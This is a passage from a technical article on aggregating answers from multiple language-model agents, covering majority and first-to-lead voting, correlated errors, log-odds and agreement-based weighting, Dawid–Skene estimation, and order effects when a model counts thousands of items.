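$$\sum_{j>n/2}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

If five reporters are each right 70% of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Adding reporters moves this figure towards 100%, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem also covers reporters who are usually wrong. If five reporters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time, and adding reporters lowers that figure further.

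MAKER's rule has no fixed number of votes. Suppose there are only two candidate answers and the votes on a step are right, wrong, right, right, right. The right answer then leads by three and wins. This sequence has probability $p^4(1-p)$. Its mirror image, in which the wrong answer wins, has probability $(1-p)^4p$. The first is more probable than the second by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^3$. The same factor applies to every winning sequence and its mirror image, however long they are, because the winner always has exactly three more votes than the loser. For a lead of $k$, the right answer therefore wins with probability

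$$P=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p=0.9$, a lead of three gives odds of $9^3=729$ to one, or $P=99.86\%$, which would leave about 1,400 errors in a million steps. A lead of seven gives odds of 4.8 million to one, which leaves about 0.2 expected errors and roughly an 80% chance of none. Raising the lead from three to seven increases the average number of votes per step, $k(2P-1)/(2p-1)$, from 3.7 to 8.7. At an error rate of one in a thousand votes, a lead of two would leave about one expected error in the whole puzzle and a lead of three about 0.001, so three was enough for gpt-4.1-mini.

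Each extra vote in an answer's lead multiplies the odds that it is correct by the same factor, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This works only if the steps are small. An agent that gets 99.9% of single moves right would complete a run of 1,000 moves without an error 37% of the time. It would almost never get the full solution right, so a vote on complete solutions would have almost no correct ones to count.

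### Independent only once the question is fixed

These formulas assume that reporters err independently and that $p$ is the same for every question. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, many more steps had two wrong answers in their first two votes when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. If errors had fallen evenly on all steps, there should have been one or two such steps at most. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of these double errors, which Meyerson and colleagues consider more important than its small effect on the average error rate.

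Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some agents read one list backwards. They mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of them wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. Because MAKER only counts exact matches, this split the votes for the same wrong move between two answers, which made it easier for the correct answer to get ahead.

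Such steps make voting fail on a harder puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested voting with a lead of three on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of $n$ pieces swap places on a line by sliding and jumping. With $n=13$ this takes 195 moves, a tiny fraction of the number in the Hanoi task. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts at $n=11$, 16% at $n=12$ and none at $n=13$. The larger GPT-5.2 solved it in 20% of attempts at $n=13$, 100% at $n=14$, none at $n=15$, 96% at $n=16$ and none at $n=17$.

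Length can't explain why the success rate jumps from 0% to 96% on a longer puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé found that errors were concentrated on a few steps, where the models were wrong more than half the time. If $p$ is 0.4, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning when the required lead is three votes and a 6% chance when it is seven. In the Hanoi puzzle, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks. Their method, in which agents plan eight moves ahead whenever the first votes on a step disagree, raised o4-mini's success at $n=13$ from 0% to 76%.

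The copies in such a vote are still independent in the sense that, on any given question, one copy's answer has no influence on another's. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) confirmed this for Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at unknown quantities. After the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the correlations between pairs of its answers were between −0.010 and 0.032. The copies' errors are correlated only across questions, because a question that is hard for one copy is hard for all of them.

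Suppose that a model is right 70% of the time overall, but that each copy has an 80% chance of being right on four questions out of five and a 30% chance on the fifth. A majority of five copies is then right 78.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% if each copy had a 70% chance on every question. A majority of a million copies is right on all the easier questions and wrong on all the harder ones, so its accuracy is 80%.

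### The effective number of reporters

A common measure of this loss is the effective number of reporters. Let $r$ be the average correlation between two reporters' errors across questions. The share of right votes among $n$ reporters then has the variance that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big).$$

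For $m$ independent reporters the variance is $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

A hundred reporters with a pairwise correlation of $r=0.2$ are equivalent to $100/20.8$, or about 4.8, independent reporters. Adding more reporters with the same correlation can't raise this above $1/r=5$.

In the example with easier and harder questions, $r$ is 0.19, so even a million copies count as at most 5.3 independent reporters. This effective number measures how much the vote share varies from question to question, not how accurate the majority is. A majority of five independent reporters would be right 83.7% of the time, but a majority of the million copies is right at most 80% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that correlation limits the accuracy of a large majority only if some shared cause pushes the reporters' accuracy below 50%. If the copies had an 80% chance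 of being right on half the questions and a 60% chance on the rest, their errors would still be correlated, but a large enough majority would be right every time.

For copies of one model, the measured values are close to the worst case. In the study of Fermi estimates, 30 answers from the median model were worth 1.08 independent ones. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. Taking a majority of three samples from one model reduced the losses from errors by only 0.001 on average. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers fairly random, so the copies were not just repeating the same text.

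Varying the instructions may not help much either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a mathematics competition entry that took the majority answer from several attempts. At a correlation of 0.3 between attempts, eight count as 2.6 independent ones. The entrants told some copies to start with small cases and others to work backwards, hoping their errors would differ, but concluded that the idea was wrong.

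Computing power used for votes could instead let one agent reason for longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two in a mathematical model where an agent fails 16% of the time after one unit of thinking, and more thinking can never bring that rate below 8%. When the correlation between attempts was 0 or 0.2, a majority vote over several short attempts beat one agent using the same total computing power. At 0.5 and 0.8, the single agent did better. The failure rates are assumed, not measured, but the model shows that a vote can beat one short attempt and still be a worse use of computing power than longer reasoning.

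### Votes from different models

Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps in Checkers Jumping largely differed between models, which suggests filling the committee with several models instead of copies of one. Mixing models helps only if they make different mistakes on the task. Wrong answers also do less damage when they are spread over many options. If 40 of 100 reporters choose the right option and the other 60 divide about evenly over nine wrong ones, the right option wins easily, but it loses if all 60 choose the same wrong one.

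Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. They used the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models would probably agree more often than chance even without shared flaws in training, but shared errors harm a vote equally whichever the cause.

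Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture, so choosing the best model from each of several companies may provide less variety than it seems to. But neither Li and Hai nor the study of Fermi estimates found a clear difference between models of the same family and others, though both examined far fewer models.

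Correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of voting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

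Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli deliberately included many items that divided people. But questions with more definite answers show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested chose the same wrong answer to one ten-option question.

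Different models still bring more variety than copies. Thirty Fermi estimates from different models were worth 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.08 for a single model. Li and Hai describe each vote as the result of a hidden score, part of which all reporters share, and estimate the correlation between these scores. It averaged 0.84 for repeated samples of one model and about 0.6 for models from different families. (These values can't go into the formula for the effective number, which needs the correlation between the errors themselves.) For an infinitely large majority of equally good reporters, their model gives an error rate of

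$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each reporter is right 80% of the time and $\rho=0.6$, the error rate falls from 20% to 14% and no further.

An equal vote can use a threshold other than a majority. If missing a security flaw is much worse than raising a false alarm, an orchestrator can raise the alarm when two of five subagents say "yes". This rule depends only on the count, so it is still order-invariant and anonymous. Li and Hai found that setting the threshold by the severity of each kind of error cut losses from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale, measured on questions they had not used for fitting. Also accounting for correlations reduced losses to 50.8. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing the 50% threshold, and choosing the new one requires only each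 reporter's error rates and the severity of each kind of error.

Voting also requires answers that can match, and two essays never match word for word. In *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, 2026), three models from different companies therefore each answered an open-ended task and then voted for the best of the three answers. The winner beat a single model's answer about half the time, no better than chance. When a separate panel of models chose the winner instead, the rate was 81%, or 61% according to judges who had no part in choosing. When the three answers came from copies of one model, these independent judges declared every comparison a tie.

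### When the first answers to arrive decide the vote

A count of votes is order-invariant, but the result of a race can depend on the order in which the votes arrive. If the race requires a lead of three, the votes (yes, yes, yes, no, no, no, no, no) give "yes", because the race ends after the third vote. In reverse order they give "no", which is also the majority of all eight. This dependence does no harm if the order is random, since the mirror-image argument already allows for every possible order. It does harm if the time an answer takes is related to what the answer is.

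Suppose a question has a shortcut. Each copy takes it with probability 0.4 and gives a wrong answer after ten seconds. Otherwise, it works the problem out and gives the right answer after a minute. An orchestrator accepts the first answer to lead by three votes. If it runs the copies one after another, it accepts the right answer 77% of the time. If it starts ten copies at once and counts the answers as they arrive, it accepts the wrong answer whenever at least three copies take the shortcut. This happens 83% of the time, so accuracy drops to 17%, even though the copies and the rule are the same and every vote still counts equally.

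In practice, quick answers are often better. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times. For one model, the shortest answer to each mathematics problem was right 63.4% of the time and the longest 28.9%. Harder problems need longer reasoning, but among attempts at the same problem, a long one is often a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. The researchers therefore proposed stopping all copies when the first three finish and taking a majority vote among those three. This was up to 33% faster than a full vote and more accurate in nearly all their tests. The shortest answers were sometimes worse, however. On one competition, those from QwQ-32B were right 66.7% of the time, against 72.3% for answers picked at random.

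*Speed is Confidence* (2026) goes further and keeps only the first answer. In an ensemble of networks that each determine when to stop computing, keeping the first answer was 5.7 percentage points more accurate than averaging the outputs. MAKER's length limit also makes use of the tendency for faster answers to be more accurate, since it excludes the slowest answers from the vote.

These results concern finished answers. An orchestrator can also interrupt copies that are still reasoning and ask for their current answers, but early agreement among those is much less reliable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MARS* that stopping when these provisional votes looked stable reduced one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 70% to 35%. On one problem, 89% of the copies initially gave the same wrong answer, and the right answer overtook it only later.

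The same thing happens within a single line of reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly asked models for their current answer while they worked and noted when it first stopped changing. The answer at that point was right 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% after complete reasoning. In the first tenth of the reasoning, two wordings of the request produced different answers 54% of the time, so the early answers were largely a product of the request.

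An orchestrator can stop a vote early without favouring quick answers. It can number the copies when it starts them and count their votes in that order, even if a later copy finishes first. It can also wait until the lead is larger than the number of copies still running. If six of ten copies agree, the other four can't change the result, so their speed doesn't matter. However, one of the stopping rules that *BARS* (2026) compares ends the vote as soon as a set number of consecutive answers agree, so the order of the votes can determine when it stops and which answer is then ahead.

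The safe lead has to be larger when answers are provisional, because a copy that switches from the leader to its rival reduces the lead by two. With 300 votes against 150, 75 such switches produce a tie. Chen and colleagues let 16 copies finish and use them to estimate how likely each remaining copy is to change its answer. Their rule assumes that most of the switches will favour the same rival, possibly an answer that no copy has yet given, and stops only when the leader would still win. In tests with 512 copies, it used 25–47% less computation than an ordinary majority vote, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 percentage points. The rule is meant to give the same result as the full vote, so if most of the copies would end up with the same wrong answer, it returns that answer sooner.

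## Votes weighted by each model's record

Copies of one model are equally likely to be right, so an equal vote works as well as one that tracks which copy gave which answer. Different models have different track records, which an equal vote doesn't take into account. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) develops two methods that use these records. One extends a 1982 result about yes-or-no votes by giving each model a weight that depends on its expected accuracy. The other needs no answer key and uses only how often the models agree with each other across many questions.

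### The log-odds weight

Suppose that reporter $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whatever the true answer is, that the reporters err independently, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone reports. A "yes" from a reporter who is right 90% of the time is nine times as probable when the truth is "yes" as when it is "no". In general, a "yes" from reporter $i$ multiplies the odds of "yes" by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a "no" divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

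$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(\text{no}\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}=\sum_{i\text{ says yes}}w_i-\sum_{i\text{ says no}}w_i,\qquad w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The answer whose supporters have the larger total weight is therefore the more probable one. No rule can be right more often than one that always picks the more probable answer, so these weights are optimal. The result comes from *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982), and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof.

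With natural logarithms, a reporter that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.405, one that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.60. A reporter that answers by tossing a coin has a weight of zero. A reporter that is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so its "yes" counts as strong evidence for "no". If the two answers aren't equally likely beforehand, the rule adds the log of the prior odds. For example, if one piece of code in ten has a security flaw, "no" starts with a lead of 2.20.

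Suppose one reporter, the expert, is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time. If the expert is right, an equal vote gives the right answer when at least two of the other four are also right, which happens 82.1% of the time. If the expert is wrong, at least three of the four must be right, which happens 47.5% of the time. The equal vote is therefore right $0.9\times0.821+0.1\times0.475=78.6\%$ of the time, so the orchestrator would do better to ask the expert alone. With log-odds weights, the expert's weight of 2.20 exceeds the others' total of 1.62, so the expert decides every question and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time.

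The other four don't affect the result here. Six of them could overrule the expert by voting unanimously, but that would raise the accuracy only to 90.1%. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) similarly notes that if two reporters are both better than chance, the optimal vote is exactly as accurate as the better one, because the better one wins every disagreement.

A vote weighted by each model's record is order-invariant but not anonymous. An orchestrator can shuffle the reports without changing the result, as long as each report keeps its model's name. A program adds up the weights, so no model has to see the names, which can influence a model that reads them.

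### More than two options

For questions with $K$ options, Ai and colleagues use the weight

$$w_i=\log\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i},$$

which is the ordinary log-odds when $K=2$. They call the method Optimal Weight. The extra factor is there because a reporter who errs has $K-1$ wrong options to choose from, so any particular one receives only a share of the errors. With four options, the expert's weight is 3.30 and each of the others has 1.50. Three of the others who agree can now overrule the expert, since three independent reporters would seldom choose the same wrong option.

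Before asking the models, the method shuffles the options of each question. The right answer is then equally likely to be A, B, C or D, and each model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong letters. Ai and colleagues also assume that the order of the options doesn't influence the models and that, given the right answer, the models err independently. They prove that, under these assumptions and with the models' true accuracies as inputs, no other rule based on the same answers is right more often than the weighted vote. The weighted vote is also more accurate than any individual model, unless one model's weight is at least as large as the sum of the others', as in the example with the expert. If all the models are equally accurate, their votes count equally.

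The doubtful assumption is that models err independently, and shuffling the answer options doesn't make it true. Shuffling spreads one model's errors across the answer letters, but two models prone to the same wrong option will still both choose it, wherever it appears. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong option.

Ai and colleagues relax the assumption to let questions vary in difficulty. Model $i$ has an ability $\beta_i$, a question has an easiness $\alpha$, and the model is right with probability $e^{\alpha\beta_i}/(K-1+e^{\alpha\beta_i})$. Models then tend to fail on the same hard questions, but weighting each model's vote by $\beta_i$ is optimal for any mix of easy and hard questions. In this version no model ever does worse than chance, so it leaves out the questions that damage a vote most, those that mislead most of the models.

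### Weights from agreement alone

Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, but measuring agreement rates requires only more queries. Ai and colleagues' second method, Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), adapts a rule for human crowds that they credit to Prelec and colleagues (2017). The original rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than one would expect from the voters' own answers.

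ISP first records, over a large set of questions, how often each model chooses each letter when another model chooses a given letter. For a new question, it counts the votes for each letter. It then predicts each model's vote from the other models' votes, after changing each of those votes to a letter different from its actual choice. ISP selects the letter whose actual votes exceed its predicted votes by the most.

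With two options, ISP, which predicts from votes that nobody cast, simplifies to a vote in which each model's weight is its average rate of agreement with the other models. The original rule, which predicts from the actual votes, becomes a vote weighted by average *disagreement*. Ai and colleagues give an example with two models that are always right and two that toss coins. The reliable models agree with the others two thirds of the time on average, and the coin-tossers half the time. When both coin-tossers are wrong, the equal vote is tied, ISP gives the right answer and the original rule gives the wrong one. Over all cases, ISP is always right, the equal vote is right 87.5% of the time and the original rule 75%.

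Ai and colleagues prove that ISP increases the expected margin of the true answer, meaning the amount by which its score exceeds the average for all options. The increase over an equal vote is

$$\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(Kp_i-1)(Kp_j-1)^2}{(N-1)K(K-1)^3}$$

for $N$ models. It is never negative if every model does at least as well as chance, and it shrinks as the number of options grows. Estimating the agreement rates from $M$ questions adds an error that falls roughly as $1/\sqrt M$.

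A larger expected margin doesn't guarantee more right answers. In the example with one expert and four weaker reporters, the expert agrees with each weaker reporter 58% of the time, and any two weaker reporters agree 52% of the time. ISP therefore gives the expert a weight of 0.58 and each of the others 0.535. The expected margin rises from 0.80 to 0.89, but any three weaker reporters still outweigh the expert and the fourth combined. So ISP gives the same answer as the equal vote on every question, and both are right 78.6% of the time.

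The agreement rates contain more information than ISP extracts. Two independent reporters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with two options their agreement rate $c_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2c_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

If two equally good reporters agree 52% of the time, then $(2p-1)^2=0.04$, so their accuracy $p$ is 60%. The expert agrees with each of them 58% of the time, which gives the expert an accuracy of 90%. Accuracies of 40% and 10% would fit just as well, so the method has to assume that no model is worse than chance. Ai and colleagues' variant OW-L finds the accuracies that best fit all the observed agreement rates and puts them into the Optimal Weight formula. Given enough questions, it would recover the ideal weights in this example. But with a thousand questions, each agreement rate still has a standard error of 1.6 points, which is large compared with the 2-point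 difference between 52% and the 50% expected by chance.

Another variant, OW-I, treats ISP's answers as the truth and scores each model against them. The expert would score 79% and the others 70%, because each of the weaker reporters helps produce the answers it is scored against. With the resulting weights of 1.33 and 0.86, the weighted vote still always matches the majority. Ai and colleagues say that OW-L and OW-I converge to the same weights as the numbers of models and questions grow, but with five reporters they can differ considerably.

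### Gains on three datasets

Ai and colleagues tested the methods on eight models, one stronger and one weaker from each of four families (GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi). They used three datasets. The first was 56,380 questions from UltraFeedback, where the task is to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. The second was 109,820 questions from MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question. The third was 11,785 cases from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. For each case, the models were given a woman's background and ten weeks of call records and predicted whether she would listen to the next message for at least ten seconds.

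The table shows the percentage of right answers when the four stronger models vote. The Dawid–Skene method also works without an answer key.

| Dataset | Equal vote | ISP | OW-L and OW-I | Dawid–Skene | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21 | 73.26 | 73.66 | 73.08 | 73.14 |
| MMLU | 89.32 | 90.01 | 90.37 | 90.10 | 91.02 |
| ARMMAN | 85.24 | 85.78 | 85.78 | 85.49 | 85.32 |

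The estimated weights improve on the equal vote by 1.45, 1.05 and 0.54 points. These gains are small but too large to be due to chance. On UltraFeedback, the weighted vote corrected 2,545 of the equal vote's errors and introduced 1,727 new ones. The last column isn't a practical alternative without an answer key, because an orchestrator couldn't identify the best single model.

On MMLU, the weighted vote scored 0.65 points below its best member, which could not happen with ideal weights and independent errors. Adding the four weaker models should also do no harm under those conditions, since the rule can give them little weight, but it lowered the better of the OW-L and OW-I scores on all three datasets, for example from 90.37% to 88.64% on MMLU. Either the estimated weights or the assumption of independence must be wrong, and probably both are.

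Ai and colleagues also tried all 16 combinations of one model per family on each dataset. OW-L beat the equal vote in 47 of the 48 tests. The largest gain was on ARMMAN, where a group of Phi-4 and three weaker models scored 70.10% with the equal vote and 84.30% with OW-L. OW-I scored 68.53% with the same four models, less than the equal vote. On that dataset, OW-L scored 84.30% with all four groups that contain Phi-4 and the weaker GPT model, so it had probably made Phi-4 the sole decider, like the expert in the earlier example.

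OW-L's one failure was also on ARMMAN, where it scored 74.48% with a group that included the larger Qwen model, compared with 74.99% for the equal vote. That Qwen model alone is right about 85% of the time. Position bias may have contributed. On ARMMAN, the weaker GPT model chose option A 76% of the time and the weaker Llama model 62%. Two models with these habits would agree on 56% of the questions even if both were guessing, and the agreement above 50% would raise OW-L's estimates of their accuracy.

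### Guessing the truths and scoring the reporters

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method for estimating reliability without an answer key. They designed it for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true value. The method often starts with provisional answers from an equal vote. It scores each observer against the provisional answers, then uses weights based on those scores to compute how probable each answer is for every question. These probabilities become the new provisional answers, and the two steps repeat until the results stop changing.

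In the example with the expert, assuming unlimited questions and equal error rates for "yes" and "no", the first scores are again 79% for the expert and 70% for the others. OW-I stops here. Dawid and Skene's method continues, using probabilities instead of definite answers, so a narrow majority counts as weak evidence. By the third round the scores are 78% and 64%, and the expert and one other reporter can outvote the remaining three. Further rounds slowly approach the true values of 90% and 60%.

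The method also estimates a separate error rate for each true answer. Suppose a subagent flags 95% of flawed code but also 40% of sound code. Its "yes" adds $\log(0.95/0.40)=0.87$ to the log-odds of a flaw, and its "no" subtracts $\log(0.60/0.05)=2.48$. Its "no" therefore shifts the log-odds almost three times as much as its "yes", a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

The votes fit equally well if every provisional truth and every reporter's reliability is reversed, so agreement can't show which version is right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to language models that judge other models' outputs, and chooses the version that agrees better with the majority votes.

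Dawid and Skene's method, like those of Ai and colleagues, assumes that reporters err independently once the true answer is fixed. If some reporters share errors, the method can overestimate their accuracy because they agree with each other. For example, say four independent reporters are each right 80% of the time, and three copies of another model always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. An equal vote is right 76.3% of the time. Because the copies always vote together, they match the result of that vote more often than the independent reporters do, so they score 84% against it while the others score 72%. These scores give the three copies a combined weight of 4.87 and the other four a combined weight of 3.87, so the copies' answer always wins. In later rounds, the copies' estimated accuracy approaches 100%, and the final answers are right only 60% of the time. With weights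 calculated from a true answer key, 0.41 for each copy and 1.39 for each of the others, the vote would be right 91.1% of the time.

Something like this may happen with real models. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) combined the judgments of 11 to 20 small and medium-sized language models. On two datasets that ask which of two answers is better or safer, the equal vote was right about 70% of the time and Dawid and Skene's method about 55%. On three other datasets, Dawid and Skene's method was ahead by 3 to 10 points.

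Zhao and colleagues attribute correlated errors to shared preferences, such as a preference for long answers, and try to separate these preferences from quality. One version of their method scored 78% and 73% on the two datasets where Dawid and Skene's method failed. By default, the method treats the strongest shared influence on the models as quality. If the length of answers influenced the models more than quality did, detecting the mistake would require some human ratings.

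### Small samples, new tasks and new versions

Scoring against an answer key keeps a group of similar models from validating its own mistakes, but a short key gives unreliable scores. After 20 scored questions, the standard error for a reporter who is right 70% of the time is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/20}$, or about 10 percentage points. Suppose five reporters all have this accuracy, but one gets 17 of the 20 right by luck and the others get 12 each. The lucky reporter's weight is 1.73 and the others' total is 1.62, so it decides every question alone. The weighted vote is then right 70% of the time, while an equal vote would be right 83.7% of the time. Such an extreme result is unlikely, but smaller differences in luck also make the weights unequal, and equal weights are optimal here.

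A perfect score is worse still, because it produces an infinite weight. A reporter who is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all 20 questions right. Berend and Kontorovich describe a remedy that adds imaginary results to the record. If a reporter has $k$ right answers out of $m$, its weight becomes

$$\log\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+m-k},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the numbers of imaginary right and wrong answers. If similar models have usually been right about 70% of the time, an orchestrator might set $\alpha=14$ and $\beta=6$. The lucky reporter's weight then falls to 1.24 and each of the others' rises to 0.62, so the other four can overrule it. The added results should reflect what is known about such models beforehand. When they do, Berend and Kontorovich prove that the rule is optimal.

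They also simulated five experts to find how many scored questions the unadjusted log-odds need. They compared the log-odds with a gentler weight, the measured accuracy minus one half, which never becomes infinite. In one test, the log-odds did best from about 13 questions per expert. In another, where each expert's accuracy was a random number between 0 and 100%, they needed about 60 to overtake the gentler weight. The version with imaginary results was better than both throughout that test. The minimum therefore varies, but with 20 questions an orchestrator shouldn't use the raw scores.

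Testing the models on more questions doesn't help if those questions are unlike the ones they will vote on. Suppose the expert was right 90% of the time on Python code but is right only 55% of the time on Rust, while the others remain at 60%. The old weights still let it decide alone, so the vote is right 55% of the time, compared with 66.5% for an equal vote. Ai and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right 73% of the time on UltraFeedback, 91% on MMLU and 85% on ARMMAN. They leave to future work weights that vary with the prompt.

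A separate record for each type of task would address this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased or unstable when a model judges unevenly, and its method can treat different kinds of output separately. But splitting 20 scored questions among four types leaves only five for each, so each accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Agreement-based methods have an advantage here because they can learn new weights from unscored questions of the new type, if there are enough.

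A model's record can also become outdated, because the aggregator will keep using the old weight if a developer replaces the model behind a name. If the 90% expert were replaced by a model that is right 60% of the time, the weighted vote would also be right 60% of the time, while an equal vote would be right 68.3%. An orchestrator can attach its records to dated model versions, such as GPT-4o-2024-11-20, which is how Ai and colleagues identify their GPT models.

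If the developer doesn't disclose the model's version, the orchestrator can periodically repeat a fixed set of scored questions. With 20 questions and an alarm at 14 or fewer right answers, it would detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% in 87% of cases, with a false alarm about once in 90 checks. It would detect a fall to 85% only 7% of the time, but that fall changes the correct weight much less, from 2.20 to 1.73.

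## A language model that reads thousands of items and reports the majority

A program can add up votes only if it can tell when two reports agree. Subagents often return paragraphs of text, so many systems leave the combining to a language model. They paste the reports one after another into its input and ask for a single answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOC*, describe this as the usual way for language-model agents to pass on results, with each agent reading the joined outputs of the agents directly before it. They write the joined text as

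$$C=R_{\pi(1)}\oplus R_{\pi(2)}\oplus\dots\oplus R_{\pi(n)},$$

where $R_i$ is the report of agent $i$, $\oplus$ joins two texts end to end, and $\pi$ sets the order, by default the order in which the agents ran. The next model receives its instructions, the question and $C$ as one long text.

Guan and colleagues contrast this with a graph neural network, in which each node combines the vectors $h_i$ of its neighbours in a weighted sum:

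$$m=\sum_i\alpha_i h_i.$$

As in Deep Sets, the sum has the same form whatever the order or number of neighbours. But the joined text depends on the order $\pi$ and grows with every report. For example, "A: yes. B: no. C: yes." and "B: no. C: yes. A: yes." are different texts, although they contain the same votes.

Different texts can still lead to the same answer. A language model that counted every vote correctly would report the same majority whatever order the votes came in, although nothing in its design would guarantee this. Guan and colleagues argue that a report's position can affect the response, but their experiments vary the number of earlier reports a model receives, not the order of those reports.

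### The same 2,000 items in seven arrangements

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, tested the effect of order with a question whose right answer can't depend on it. They gave fifteen language models a list of 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. In five tasks, the models decided whether most film-review excerpts were positive or negative, whether most texts named a person or a place, whether "java" usually meant the place or the programming language, whether most tweets contained "the" once or more than once, and whether most answers to a set of school mathematics problems were odd or even.

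In every list, 1,100 items had one label and 900 had the other. The researchers used only items that two of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had both labelled correctly when given one item at a time. They made each label the majority in turn, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

Each list came in seven arrangements. One was a random shuffle. Four grouped items by label, with the majority items at the start, at the end, in the middle, or half at each end. The last two alternated labels for most of the list and put the 200 surplus majority items in the middle or at the two ends.

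The table shows results for ten of the models. Some replies contained no usable answer, often because the model reached its output limit. The second and third columns leave these replies out, and the fourth counts them as wrong.

| Model | Right answers, all arrangements (%) | Gap between best and worst arrangement (points) | Gap if unusable replies count as wrong (points) | Unusable replies (%) |
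|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.0 | 43.5 | 33.3 | 21.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.6 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 75.5 | 61.7 | 56.7 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.0 | 67.4 | 63.3 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 2.2 |
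| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 64.0 | 91.1 | 63.3 | 28.1 |

Among usable replies, the gap was at least 40 points for all fifteen models. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro mean little, because it gave a usable answer in only about one run in nine. MiniMax M2.7, which isn't in the table, failed even more often, in 95% of its runs.

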